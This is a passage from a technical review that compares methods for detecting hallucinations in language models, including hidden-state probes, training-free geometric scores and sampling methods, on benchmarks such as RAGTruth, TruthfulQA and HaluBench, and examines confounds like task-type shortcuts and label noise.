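Probes work on every family here. On HaluBench the twelve models give similar results, with SAPLMA scoring 0.895 on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.911 on Llama-3.3-70B. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scores higher on the larger model in each family that has a direct comparison, rising from 0.656 on the 8B Llama model to 0.751 on the 70B, and from 0.671 on the 8B Qwen3 model to 0.706 on the 32B. Size probably matters more on TruthfulQA because the model reads other people's answers without the kind of supporting passage that HaluBench supplies. It has to rely on its training, and a larger model has usually retained more facts.

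The simpler variant does as well as DRIFT or better on average, so DRIFT's distinctive feature, its use of differences between layers, doesn't seem to help. The sweep shows that probes work across model families when they are retrained for each model. It doesn't include EigenScore, semantic entropy or perplexity, so it can't show how a geometric score would compare.

### Single-pass scores against probes

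*OpenHalDet* tests 16 detectors, but none is a single-pass geometric score such as LLM-Check's hidden score, D-Score or Chain-of-Embedding. EigenScore's poor averages therefore don't show how well those scores would perform.

PARALLAX includes HalluShift, which in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version is a single number, equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the answer's average hidden state at 60% of the model's depth and at 85%. A high value means that the later layers changed the vector's direction a lot. Because the score is computed from the answer itself, the supplied-answer protocol is a fair test of it. HalluShift scores 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench, compared with 0.75 and 0.91 for SAPLMA.

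HalluShift's result of 0.31 on 500 HaluBench answers is too far below 0.5 to be chance. Hallucinated answers evidently changed direction less between the two layers than correct ones did, the opposite of what the method assumes. Someone who knew this in advance could reverse the score and get 0.69, better than most of the label-free methods in the table. But on RAGTruth the same score gets 0.52, so there is no general rule for whether to reverse it. HalluShift is also a much cruder statistic than D-Score, so its failure doesn't show that D-Score would fail.

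A much better test of LLM-Check's attention score comes from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which compared the score with probes trained on the same kind of signal. Three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5) generated their own answers to questions from six datasets, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. The datasets were TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, CoQA, SQuAD v2, HaluEval-QA and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

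The attention score gives every head's log-determinant equal weight. Binkowski and colleagues instead kept the log-determinants separate and trained a logistic regression on them. Both detectors therefore use the same information and differ only in whether the head weights are equal or learned from labels.

Their own method, LapEigvals, replaces the log-determinants with a different summary. It treats each head's attention map as a network in which tokens are linked by the attention they pay to one another, and computes one value per token:

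value = (average attention the token receives from itself and later tokens) − (attention it pays to itself)

If a token attends to itself with weight 0.6 and the two tokens after it attend to it with weights 0.1 and 0.2, the average of these three weights is 0.3, and the token's value is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. These values are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, because the matrix is triangular and they are its diagonal entries. LapEigvals keeps the largest values from each head (between 5 and 100 of them), compresses the values from all heads to 512 numbers, and trains a logistic regression on them.

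The figures are averages over the six datasets:

| Model | Attention score | Probe on log-determinants | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 0.799 | 0.840 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.545 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.542 | 0.792 | 0.821 |

The attention score, which uses a fixed formula, reaches at most 0.594 on any dataset, while the trained probe on log-determinants reaches at least 0.690 on every dataset. The log-determinants therefore contain information about errors, but adding them up with equal weights loses most of it.

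The attention score's weakness here may come partly from the set-up. Sriramanan and colleagues reported results from its best layer on each dataset, whereas Binkowski and colleagues appear to combine all layers in their main results. The answers in the Binkowski study are also short, while the attention score's 0.72 on FAVA-Annotation came from longer passages with marked errors. Choosing a good layer might recover a few hundredths, but it seems unlikely to recover 0.2.

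The probes' scores may be slightly too high. Binkowski and colleagues tried five settings for the number of eigenvalues and reported the best, seemingly chosen by its test score. This could account for part of LapEigvals' lead over the simpler probe. The main results also use answers generated at temperature 1.0. In a separate test on TriviaQA, all the probes did better at higher temperatures, so they might do worse on a chatbot that runs at a low temperature.

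Still, these results agree well with those of Li and colleagues, who trained on hidden states instead of attention maps. On Llama-3.2-3B, LapEigvals scores 0.832 on TriviaQA, 0.828 on HaluEval-QA and 0.787 on TruthfulQA, while SAPLMA, the hidden-state method, scores 0.827, 0.819 and 0.752. Each group wrote its own code, and both used GPT-4o-mini to label answers that the Llama model generated. By contrast, published figures for semantic entropy on this model differ by as much as 0.33 on a single dataset.

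## Results on summaries, document-based answers and long texts

A short answer usually makes one claim, while a summary or a longer text makes many, and most benchmarks label the whole text a hallucination if a single claim is false. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-2-7B describes a restaurant from structured data. One phrase in the description of about a hundred words mentions free WiFi, but according to the data there is none. A detector that averages hidden states over the whole answer has to pick up that error from two or three tokens among more than a hundred.

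These tasks also put the source in the prompt. The output only has to stay within that source, so a true detail that is missing from it still counts as a hallucination. The model may have learned such a detail in training and so be confident about it.

Sampling methods have a further problem with summaries. Two faithful summaries of the same article can pick out different facts, so disagreement among samples doesn't imply an error.

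### Summaries

The only summarization dataset in *OpenHalDet* is XSum, where the model summarizes a document in one sentence. The table shows the AUROCs Li and colleagues report. PRISM is a supervised probe that uses hidden states produced under a special prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.533 | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.501 | 0.521 |
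| Semantic entropy | 0.561 | 0.521 | 0.523 | 0.520 | 0.531 |
| Perplexity | 0.579 | 0.644 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.700 | 0.644 | 0.592 | 0.589 | 0.631 |
| SAPLMA | 0.566 | 0.666 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| PRISM | 0.624 | 0.677 | 0.655 | 0.665 | 0.655 |

None of the 16 detectors works well here, with no score above 0.70 on any of the four models. EigenScore and semantic entropy do about as well as a random score would on 200 answers if someone decided, after seeing the results, whether high or low values indicate hallucination.

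The ranking of the better methods is uncertain. On Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest Llama tested, the sampling-based SelfCheckGPT beats the SAPLMA probe by 0.134. Their 95% intervals barely overlap, so the lead is probably real for that model's summaries. SAPLMA leads by 0.02 to 0.06 on the other three models, which is within sampling error for a test set of this size, and the two methods' averages are practically the same. The apparent winner on summaries would therefore have depended on whether the test used only Llama-3.2-3B or only a Qwen model.

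Semantic entropy's grouping rule works poorly on summaries. "A storm has closed three schools in Wales" and "Schools in Wales have closed after a storm damaged roads" are compatible, but each contains a detail the other lacks, so they go into separate groups. If all five samples for every article end up in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is always ln 5 and can't rank the summaries. SelfCheckGPT checks for contradictions instead, which may explain why it does better with the same samples. A sample contradicts the main summary if it says four schools closed instead of three, but not if it leaves out the number.

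The labels may also limit every method's performance. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is instructed to mark a summary correct if it agrees with the reference summary, and hallucinated if it matches a known wrong answer or introduces fabricated facts. Neither rule covers a faithful summary that picks a different fact from the reference. If the judge sometimes marks such summaries as hallucinated, the detectors must partly predict which facts the reference writer chose.

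A shortage of training data is a less convincing explanation for the probes' weak results. A 60/20/20 split with 200 test answers implies that SAPLMA trained on about 600 summaries. On TruthfulQA, it trained on fewer answers, about 460, and still scored 0.752 with the same model.

### Why results on RAGTruth disagree

RAGTruth is the main test for answers based on documents. It contains 17,790 answers from six models to 2,965 prompts, in which people marked the unsupported passages. The prompts cover three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text).

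Published results for probes on RAGTruth range from below 0.5 to almost 0.9. In *OpenHalDet*, the SAPLMA probe scores 0.703 to 0.780 on the four models. Perplexity scores 0.621 to 0.738, SelfCheckGPT 0.606 to 0.713, semantic entropy 0.513 to 0.612 and EigenScore 0.531 to 0.565. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.46 for SAPLMA and 0.47 for DRIFT, and call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use internal states. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) later reported 0.879 to 0.894 with a plain logistic regression.

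| Study | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | Training and test answers | Probe results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The tested model | GPT-4o-mini | 60% and 20% of the dataset | SAPLMA 0.70–0.78 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Most likely RAGTruth's six models | People | 400 and 100 | SAPLMA 0.46, DRIFT 0.47 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | The tested model | People | About 2,500 and 450 | SAPLMA 0.75, logistic regression 0.80 |
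| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth's six models | People | 15,090 and 2,700 | Logistic regression 0.88–0.89 |

Having a model read answers it didn't write can't explain the low scores, because Rathmayr and colleagues do this too and their probes do best of all. Sampling error alone can't explain them either. With 100 test answers, about 31 of them hallucinated, an uninformative score has a standard error of 0.063, so a result of 0.46 is compatible with guessing but not with a true value of 0.75. The remaining possible explanations are the mix of tasks and the amount of training data.

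### Guessing from the task

Dubanowska and colleagues started from ReDeEP, which had the best published results on RAGTruth among detectors that use internal states. ReDeEP combines measurements of how much the model attends to the source and how much its feedforward layers, which store much of its own knowledge, change the hidden states. They noticed that ReDeEP does much better on RAGTruth as a whole than on its separate tasks.

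The reason is that data-to-text answers are hallucinated far more often than the others. For Llama-2-7B, the published figures imply that 123 of the 150 data-to-text answers in the test set contain a hallucination, compared with 52 of 150 answers to questions and 51 of 150 summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a "naïve classifier" that outputs 1 for data-to-text and 0 for everything else, without looking at the answer. Data-to-text makes up 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) but only 27 of the 224 correct ones (12.1%). With ties counted as half, the AUROC is

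0.5 + (0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712

These are the results for Llama-2-7B by task:

| Method | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

SAPLMA scores fairly well in the last column but does only slightly better than guessing within any one task. A probe can easily learn the shortcut because data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last-layer hidden states to recognise those prompts, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0.

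The same is true of Llama-2-13B, where guessing from the task alone scores 0.809, compared with published scores of 0.803 for SAPLMA, 0.809 for a semantic entropy probe and up to 0.824 for ReDeEP. Rathmayr and colleagues still list these three results, without the guessing baseline, as the prior work to beat.

The logistic regression may perform better than its AUROC in the table suggests. That AUROC always equals the printed recall or precision to four digits, which suggests it was computed from yes/no predictions rather than probabilities, because the AUROC of yes/no predictions is the average of the recalls on the two classes. Discarding the probabilities usually lowers AUROC, but the paper reports the best-performing layer, which raises it. The within-task scores of 0.64 to 0.69 are therefore rough, but they are the fairest in the table for a probe trained on a single model's answers.

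This casts doubt on the RAGTruth column in *OpenHalDet*, which gives a single score per model and doesn't split it by task. If the data mix the three tasks, a detector could score about as high as SAPLMA's 0.70 to 0.78 from task type alone. Perplexity's scores could also reflect task type, since text copied from structured data may be more or less predictable than a news summary. The gap of 0.16 to 0.23 between SAPLMA and EigenScore would then be weak evidence about which one detects unsupported claims.

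The shortcut may also explain some of the low scores in PARALLAX. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their 500 RAGTruth answers as news and question answering, which suggests they left out data-to-text. If so, their 0.46 is best compared with SAPLMA's 0.57 on questions and 0.60 on summaries. With 100 test answers, those differences could be due to chance.

PARALLAX reports a score of 0.78 for its classifier on variance across samples. This is more than four standard errors above chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated temperature of 0. The result isn't reliable evidence for sampling until someone reproduces it, but PARALLAX also can't call the benchmark unsolved while reporting that score.

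### A probe on a model that only reads

Rathmayr and colleagues use an "observer", a language model that processes the source, the question and the finished answer in one forward pass without generating text. They average its hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, compress the average to 512 numbers, and train a logistic regression on RAGTruth's human labels. The four observers are three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Observer size makes little difference, as a 3-billion-parameter observer scores 0.879 and a 14-billion-parameter one scores 0.894.

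The compression matters because these probes overfit. Without it, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training answers than on the test answers, even with 15,090 training answers. Compression reduced the gap to about 0.01. DRIFT's input on Llama-3.3-70B has 49,164 numbers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 400 answers to train it on. Their learning curves for RAGTruth are still unstable at 400 answers, while their results on HaluBench hardly improved beyond 20. RAGTruth must therefore be a harder problem with a fainter signal, but not the impossible one their paper suggests.

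Task type alone can't explain the scores of 0.88 and 0.89, because the probes still score 0.858 to 0.870 on questions, 0.861 to 0.880 on data-to-text and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries when each task is scored separately. But each of these figures pools answers from six generators, whose hallucination rates differ widely. Dubanowska and colleagues report hallucinations in 6% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 65% of Mistral-7B's. The probes could therefore be using a shortcut, since ranking answers only by their generator's usual error rate would also score well.

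How well can be worked out from the listed rates, if each generator wrote the same number of answers:

| Task | Generator alone (calculated) | Observer probes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.73 | 0.858–0.870 |
| Data-to-text | 0.85 | 0.861–0.880 |
| Summaries | 0.78 | 0.770–0.838 |

The calculation is rough because the test answers have somewhat lower hallucination rates than the listed ones. Even so, the probes score far higher on questions than they could by recognising the generator alone, while on summaries and data-to-text they may have learned little more than to tell GPT-4's prose from Mistral's.

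Rathmayr and colleagues report some evidence against this reading. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the probes' scores by about 0.02 at most, so the probes don't depend on having seen each generator's style. The control isn't decisive, though, because RAGTruth contains three sizes of Llama-2 and two GPT models, so a left-out model usually has a close relative in the training data. Scores within a single generator are a more reliable guide to choosing a detector for one model.

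Answer length alone is a weak score for detecting hallucinations in summaries (0.515) and data-to-text (0.482), though it does better on questions (0.712). The low score on summaries is some evidence that D-Score's results on RAGTruth summaries are not just an effect of length.

Rathmayr and colleagues also include the control that PARALLAX lacked, a trained detector that works from the text alone. LettuceDetect is a small language model fine-tuned on the same annotations to mark unsupported passages. Its larger version, with 396 million parameters, reaches 0.864, so the observers' hidden states add only 0.015 to 0.030. Averaging its score with the best probe's gives 0.924, which means that the two make partly different mistakes. (They chose the pairing and the weights on the test answers, but by their estimate this inflates the result by only about 0.002.)

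They also asked each observer directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The results ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, far below the probe on the same observer. They conclude that the hidden states carry information that the model's verdict doesn't. That may be true, but the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers, from which it could learn how often errors occur for each task and each generator, while the prompted model was given no labelled answers. A comparison within one task and one generator would separate the two explanations.

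There is little evidence that any kind of detector works on summaries from a single known model. On Llama-2-7B's summaries, Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression gets 0.638 and SAPLMA 0.596. On larger sets of RAGTruth summaries from the same model, D-Score reached 0.573 and the hidden score 0.541. The probes were tested on 150 summaries, and at that size the standard error for an uninformative score is 0.05. The probes' lead over single-pass geometric scores is therefore not established for summaries, though it is for question answering.

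### Long texts

A single label for a whole answer is of little use when the answer is long, because nearly every long answer contains some error and the user needs to know which parts are wrong. In RAGTruth, for example, 95% of Llama-2-13B's data-to-text answers contain at least one error.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train probes that score each token as the model writes it. They focus on false entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. They judge entities against real-world facts rather than a document in the prompt. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B describes a US Supreme Court case about searches of mobile phones. It gets the citation and the petitioner right, but invents a name for the victim of a shooting and gives the wrong date for the shooting.

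Obeso and colleagues prompt models for long, detailed answers about topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searches the web and labels each entity in the answers as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers count entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of each token, at a layer 95% of the way through the model. Training it to flag every token of a false entity would blur the signal, because perhaps only some of them are wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". The training objective therefore shifts gradually from using each token's score to using the highest score within each entity. If the three tokens of a false date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the date as a whole scores 0.9 and counts as detected. For a correct entity, every token has to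 score low.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.87, and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts reaches 0.71. The headline figure of 0.90 comes from a probe trained together with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inserted into the language model. The adapters change the model's hidden states and potentially its answers, so Obeso and colleagues add a penalty to keep the changes small. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged, so its 0.87 is the fair figure to compare with other detectors that do the same. Even this lower figure is 0.16 above semantic entropy, a lead about as large as SAPLMA's on question answering in *OpenHalDet*.

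The labels are the weak point. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities, but with so few entities, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The annotation caught 729 of the 904 errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 20% of the entities in a text were false, about 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong.

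Random mistakes in the labels would pull all the detectors' scores towards 0.5 and shrink the gap between them. Systematic mistakes are worse for the comparison because they can favour the probe. Claude probably struggles to confirm obscure but correct details, and "insufficient information" counts as a hallucination. A probe trained on such labels can learn to flag obscure entities, which raises its score on test data labelled the same way. Semantic entropy doesn't use the labels, so it can't learn the annotator's errors. Some of the 0.16 gap may come from this, though it would take a lot of systematic error to account for all of it.

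Obeso and colleagues compare their probes with token entropy, perplexity, semantic entropy and the model's own evaluation of its sentences, but not with a geometric score. EigenScore would need substantial changes to be included in such a comparison, because it produces one number per question and can't identify a specific error such as a wrong date. D-Score and the hidden score could in principle run on a sliding window of tokens. The closest evidence for them comes from FAVA-Annotation, where they scored 0.57 to 0.67 at ranking whole passages. Finding a false name in a page of mostly correct text is a different task.

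## Why labelled probes usually lead on familiar data

A training-free score measures a property of the hidden states that its designers chose in advance as a sign of error, while a probe learns one from labelled answers. On data like those it was trained on, much of a probe's lead seems to come from a very simple property, the average position of the hidden states, which scores based on spread mostly don't measure.

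### A shift in the average

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured this property with three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets: TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of information-seeking dialogues. They used a supplied-answer test with paired data, in which the same prompts come with both correct and hallucinated responses. They took the hidden state of the last token in each response. The mean shift is the average hidden state of the hallucinated responses minus that of the correct ones.

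| What the classifier sees | AUROC, mean of nine model-dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| The same, plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Whole hidden state, plain logistic regression | 0.928 |
| Whole hidden state, logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the last row, where removing one direction out of roughly 4,000 drops detection to chance. If the classifier there is a logistic regression, as in the rest of the comparison, this result was inevitable. Removing that direction gives the two classes the same average in the training data, and the best logistic regression then assigns every answer the same probability. The classes may still differ in other ways. Suppose that correct answers all sit at 0 on some scale, while half the wrong ones sit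 at −1 and half at +1. The averages are equal, so logistic regression can't separate the classes, although distance from zero separates them perfectly. A geometric score might pick up distance from the centre, so the last row can't rule out a signal of that kind.

A better argument comes from a small neural network that Lee and colleagues trained on the same hidden states. It can learn curved boundaries, so it would have found a pattern like the one in the example, but it scored within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression in all nine cases. A straight boundary therefore seems to be enough when each response is represented by a single vector.

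Even if the classes differ mainly in their means, the whole hidden state does much better than the mean shift alone because the other directions help cancel noise. Suppose an error raises one number by one standard deviation and leaves a second unchanged, but the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.8. The first number alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. A probe that also subtracts part of the second number removes much of the noise and reaches 0.88, although the second number does not help detect errors by itself. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier built for two classes with different means and the same noise, reached 0.920 once Lee and colleagues stabilised its noise estimate, closing 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

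They also built twelve more elaborate detectors, and none beat logistic regression. Eleven have in-distribution scores, which run from 0.680 to 0.890. (The twelfth aligns one dataset's hidden states with another's, so it has no such score.) Some of these detectors were weak. One joins the hidden states of three layers, including the middle one, and scores 0.870, while logistic regression on the middle layer alone scores 0.941. Extra layers shouldn't lower the score that much, so that design was probably badly tuned. A cross-layer attention probe from another group, run from its official code, is a stronger comparison and scored 0.928.

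The 0.952 comes from using the best layer for each model and dataset, picked after the results were known. This hardly matters, because averaging five probes, with their layers chosen by cross-validation within the training data, gives 0.954.

### What a measure of spread can't see

Lee and colleagues don't apply their finding to log-determinant scores, but a short calculation shows what it would imply. This is reasoning about an idealised case, not a result from their paper. Suppose the hidden states of wrong answers have exactly the same distribution as those of right answers, except that an error moves all of them by the same vector δ. The Mahalanobis distance Δ measures the size of that move relative to the noise:

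Δ = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix that both classes share. If the distributions are Gaussian, the best linear probe has

AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two answers, each with its own noise. At a distance of 2 this gives Φ(1.41), or about 0.92.

Now take a score computed from the spread of several vectors, either the tokens of one answer or the final states of several samples. If an error adds δ to every vector, it also adds δ to their average. Subtracting the average removes δ completely:

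(xᵢ + δ) − (x̄ + δ) = xᵢ − x̄

The centred covariance matrix and its determinant are unchanged, so the score has the same distribution for right and wrong answers. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5 however large δ is. The probe's AUROC on the same data is 0.92.

### How the actual scores centre their vectors

The argument is exact only if a score subtracts the average token or the average sample, and none of the three log-determinant or rank scores in this comparison clearly does.

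EigenScore comes closest in name. The published formula of Chen and colleagues does contain a centring matrix, but it appears to work over features: it subtracts from each answer's vector the average of that vector's own thousands of numbers, not the average of the ten answers. A common shift therefore survives. It just has very little influence. Leaving aside the small constant α, the determinant is the product of two factors. One depends only on the differences between the answers' vectors, which a common shift doesn't touch. The other is h², where h is the distance from the origin to the flat surface through the vectors. If a shift changes h to h′, the score changes by

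(2/K) · ln(h′/h)

With ten samples, a 10% increase in h raises EigenScore by 0.019. In the Stanley Cup example, where the model repeated the same wrong team every time, the score was about 2 below the cut-off in natural logarithms, a gap about a hundred times larger than that increase. The shift can also raise or lower the score, depending on whether δ moves the surface away from the origin or towards it.

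LLM-Check computes its hidden score without centring, and the same formula applies with the number of tokens in place of K. For a text of 100 tokens, a 10% change in h changes the score by 0.002.

A data shift could change D-Score by changing the length of the tokens' average vector. Raimondi and colleagues use the uncentred matrix, whose largest singular value often mainly reflects that average and sets the threshold for the other values. In the earlier example, the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 0.5, τ = 4, and the score is 3. If a shift lengthens the average vector and raises the first value to 13, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.25 and the score falls to 2. The wrong answer would then look safer, while a shift that shortened the average vector could have the opposite effect. Raimondi and colleagues leave centred versions to future work, but running both versions on the same texts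 would be an easy way to test whether D-Score detects extra directions, as they theorise, or partly a change in the average.

The other assumption, that errors do not change the spread, is also only an approximation. Lee and colleagues support it by comparing the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two classes' covariance matrices on TruthfulQA, which correlate at 0.96 to 0.98. But correlation does not reflect differences in scale. If every eigenvalue of one class were double that of the other, the correlation would be 1 and the log-determinants would still differ. Their matrices also describe how hidden states vary from one response to another, while D-Score and the hidden score measure variation among tokens within one response, and EigenScore measures variation among samples for one question. These kinds of spread may well differ between right and wrong answers, and EigenScore's better results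 on question answering suggest that they sometimes do.

The study's own result for LLM-Check, exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, probably doesn't confirm the calculation. Lee and colleagues ran every method on the same stored hidden states, which come from the last token only. LLM-Check measures spread across tokens, so it has nothing to measure when there is only one.

### How far paired data exaggerate the shift

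An AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.35. When models wrote their own answers in *OpenHalDet*, the SAPLMA probe averaged AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, which correspond to distances of only 0.9 to 1.2. The comparison is loose because the datasets and probes differ, but it suggests that a distance of 2 is optimistic for real use.

Supplied answers often have weaknesses, such as a recognisable style, that could enlarge the shift. Lee and colleagues checked length, which alone scores 0.511 to 0.610, and rightly conclude that it can't account for their probes' performance. They did not train a classifier on the words of the responses, which would be a much stronger control. Their TruthfulQA set also has about five answers to each question, and they say the cross-validation folds are balanced by label but not whether answers to the same question stay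 in the same fold.

The evidence that the direction is related to truth comes from one experiment. Moving Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along the direction changed accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by 0.058 between the two ends of the range, while ten random directions produced no trend. This shows that the direction affects the model's choice of answers. But the multiple-choice options are also supplied answers, so a direction that captured the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers might have the same effect.

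The result hardest to reconcile with the theory is in the paper's limitations section. On answers that the instruction-tuned Qwen model wrote itself, the direction learned from paired TruthfulQA data scored 0.477, and it was almost perpendicular to the mean shift between the model's own right and wrong answers. The success of probes trained on a model's own answers suggests that those answers do have a mean shift, but a different one from the shift Lee and colleagues measured on the paired data.

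### The same measurements with and without labels

A fixed formula can discard useful information even when it starts from the same hidden states as a probe. In the tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HalluShift uses only the angle by which an answer's average hidden state turns between two layers. The DRIFT probe uses the cosine of that angle and the full vectors of change, and learns from labels which changes go with errors. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, HalluShift scores 0.43 and DRIFT 0.73.

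Suppose the vector turns 10 degrees to the left between the two layers for correct answers and 10 degrees to the right for incorrect ones. HalluShift records the same angle for both, so it can't distinguish them, whereas a probe that takes the vector of change as input can separate them perfectly.

Labels also let the probe learn whether a high score indicates a hallucination or a correct answer. Reversing HalluShift's scores would raise its result from 0.43 to 0.57, so knowing the direction accounts for 0.14 of DRIFT's 0.30 lead. The richer input accounts for at most the remaining 0.16, and possibly much less, because DRIFT gets only 0.595 on the same dataset in the paper's transfer table.

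Lee and colleagues provide a cleaner example, also on TruthfulQA, in which they reduced the hidden states to five directions before training a classifier. The AUROC was 0.795 when they chose the directions along which the hidden states varied most, and 0.926 when they used the labels to choose them. The mean shift accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, so choosing directions by variance can easily miss it. With 100 directions, the unlabelled choice reached 0.925, presumably because those directions included most of the shift.

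### Confident errors

Any score that uses variation to detect errors, such as semantic entropy, misses myths that the model repeats every time, however well it measures variation.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's classifier, which uses variance across samples, gets an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA. They attribute this to such myths, but the explanation doesn't fit the number very well. They describe the classifier as a logistic regression trained on labelled answers from the same dataset. If myths vary little across samples, it should have learned that low variance indicates an error and scored about 0.73. Each question also appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so if the samples depend only on the question, the score should be near 0.5 however much myths vary.

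A leak between training and test data could explain the score of 0.27. The split keeps the proportion of labels the same, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't say whether it keeps both copies of a question on one side. If it doesn't, a classifier that memorised a question from its wrong-answer copy would also flag the right-answer copy, and would score well below 0.5. However, they describe HaluEval and MedHallu as pairs too, and the same method scores 0.69 and 0.57 on those, so the 0.27 remains unexplained. The Stanley Cup example illustrates the problem better.

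A probe does not rely on answers varying between samples, so it can learn to recognise confident errors if its training data contain enough of them. Hidden states may or may not hold information about such errors beyond what the samples and token probabilities show.

### What each signal adds to the others

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, approached this by adding signals one at a time. Three models wrote short answers to 3,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about named entities) and MMLU (multiple choice). For each question they generated one main answer and 20 random samples. They then trained classifiers to predict whether the main answer was wrong, using four nested sets of features:

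- eight numbers that describe how the answers group by meaning, including semantic entropy and the size of the largest group;
- these plus ten statistics of the main answer's token probabilities;
- these plus the hidden state of the answer's last token at layer 17, compressed to 128 or 512 numbers;
- these plus attention statistics and the size of each layer's update to the hidden state, also compressed.

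| Dataset and model | Samples | + token probabilities | + hidden state | + attention and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
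| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Adding the hidden state raises the score by 0.009 on average. Extra features can't remove information, so the drops of up to 0.005 at three steps give a rough idea of the noise. Only two of the hidden state's gains clearly exceed that noise, 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA, both with the instruction-tuned Qwen model.

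SAPLMA's leads over semantic entropy in *OpenHalDet* are much larger, at 0.10 to 0.22. The difference is partly that every column in the table is a supervised classifier, including the first. That classifier learns from labels how to weigh its eight numbers, and it uses 20 samples instead of five. The answers are also short, which suits methods that group them by meaning. Still, the results weaken the case that sampling misses most of what a probe detects, at least on questions like these.

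The order of the steps also matters. Liang and colleagues add the samples first, so the gain they measure from the hidden state excludes any information the two share. They don't report a classifier that starts from the hidden state and adds samples afterwards. Someone who already has 20 samples and a set of labels can expect a small gain from adding the hidden state, but the study doesn't show whether 20 samples would be worth generating for someone with a working probe.

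The hidden state helps most with detecting confident errors. Liang and colleagues dropped the answers that the model gave low probabilities and tested the classifiers on the rest. They used the area under the precision-recall curve because dropping answers changes the share that are wrong. All the classifiers got worse as the remaining errors became more confident, but the hidden state's advantage grew on the two open-ended datasets. On MMLU, the ranking of the classifiers no longer held.

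They also tested established scores alongside the classifiers. Semantic entropy captured most of what the sample-based classifier could find. EigenScore fell to chance on MMLU because samples of one option letter produce nearly identical hidden states. It also failed on the multiple-choice sets in *OpenHalDet*.

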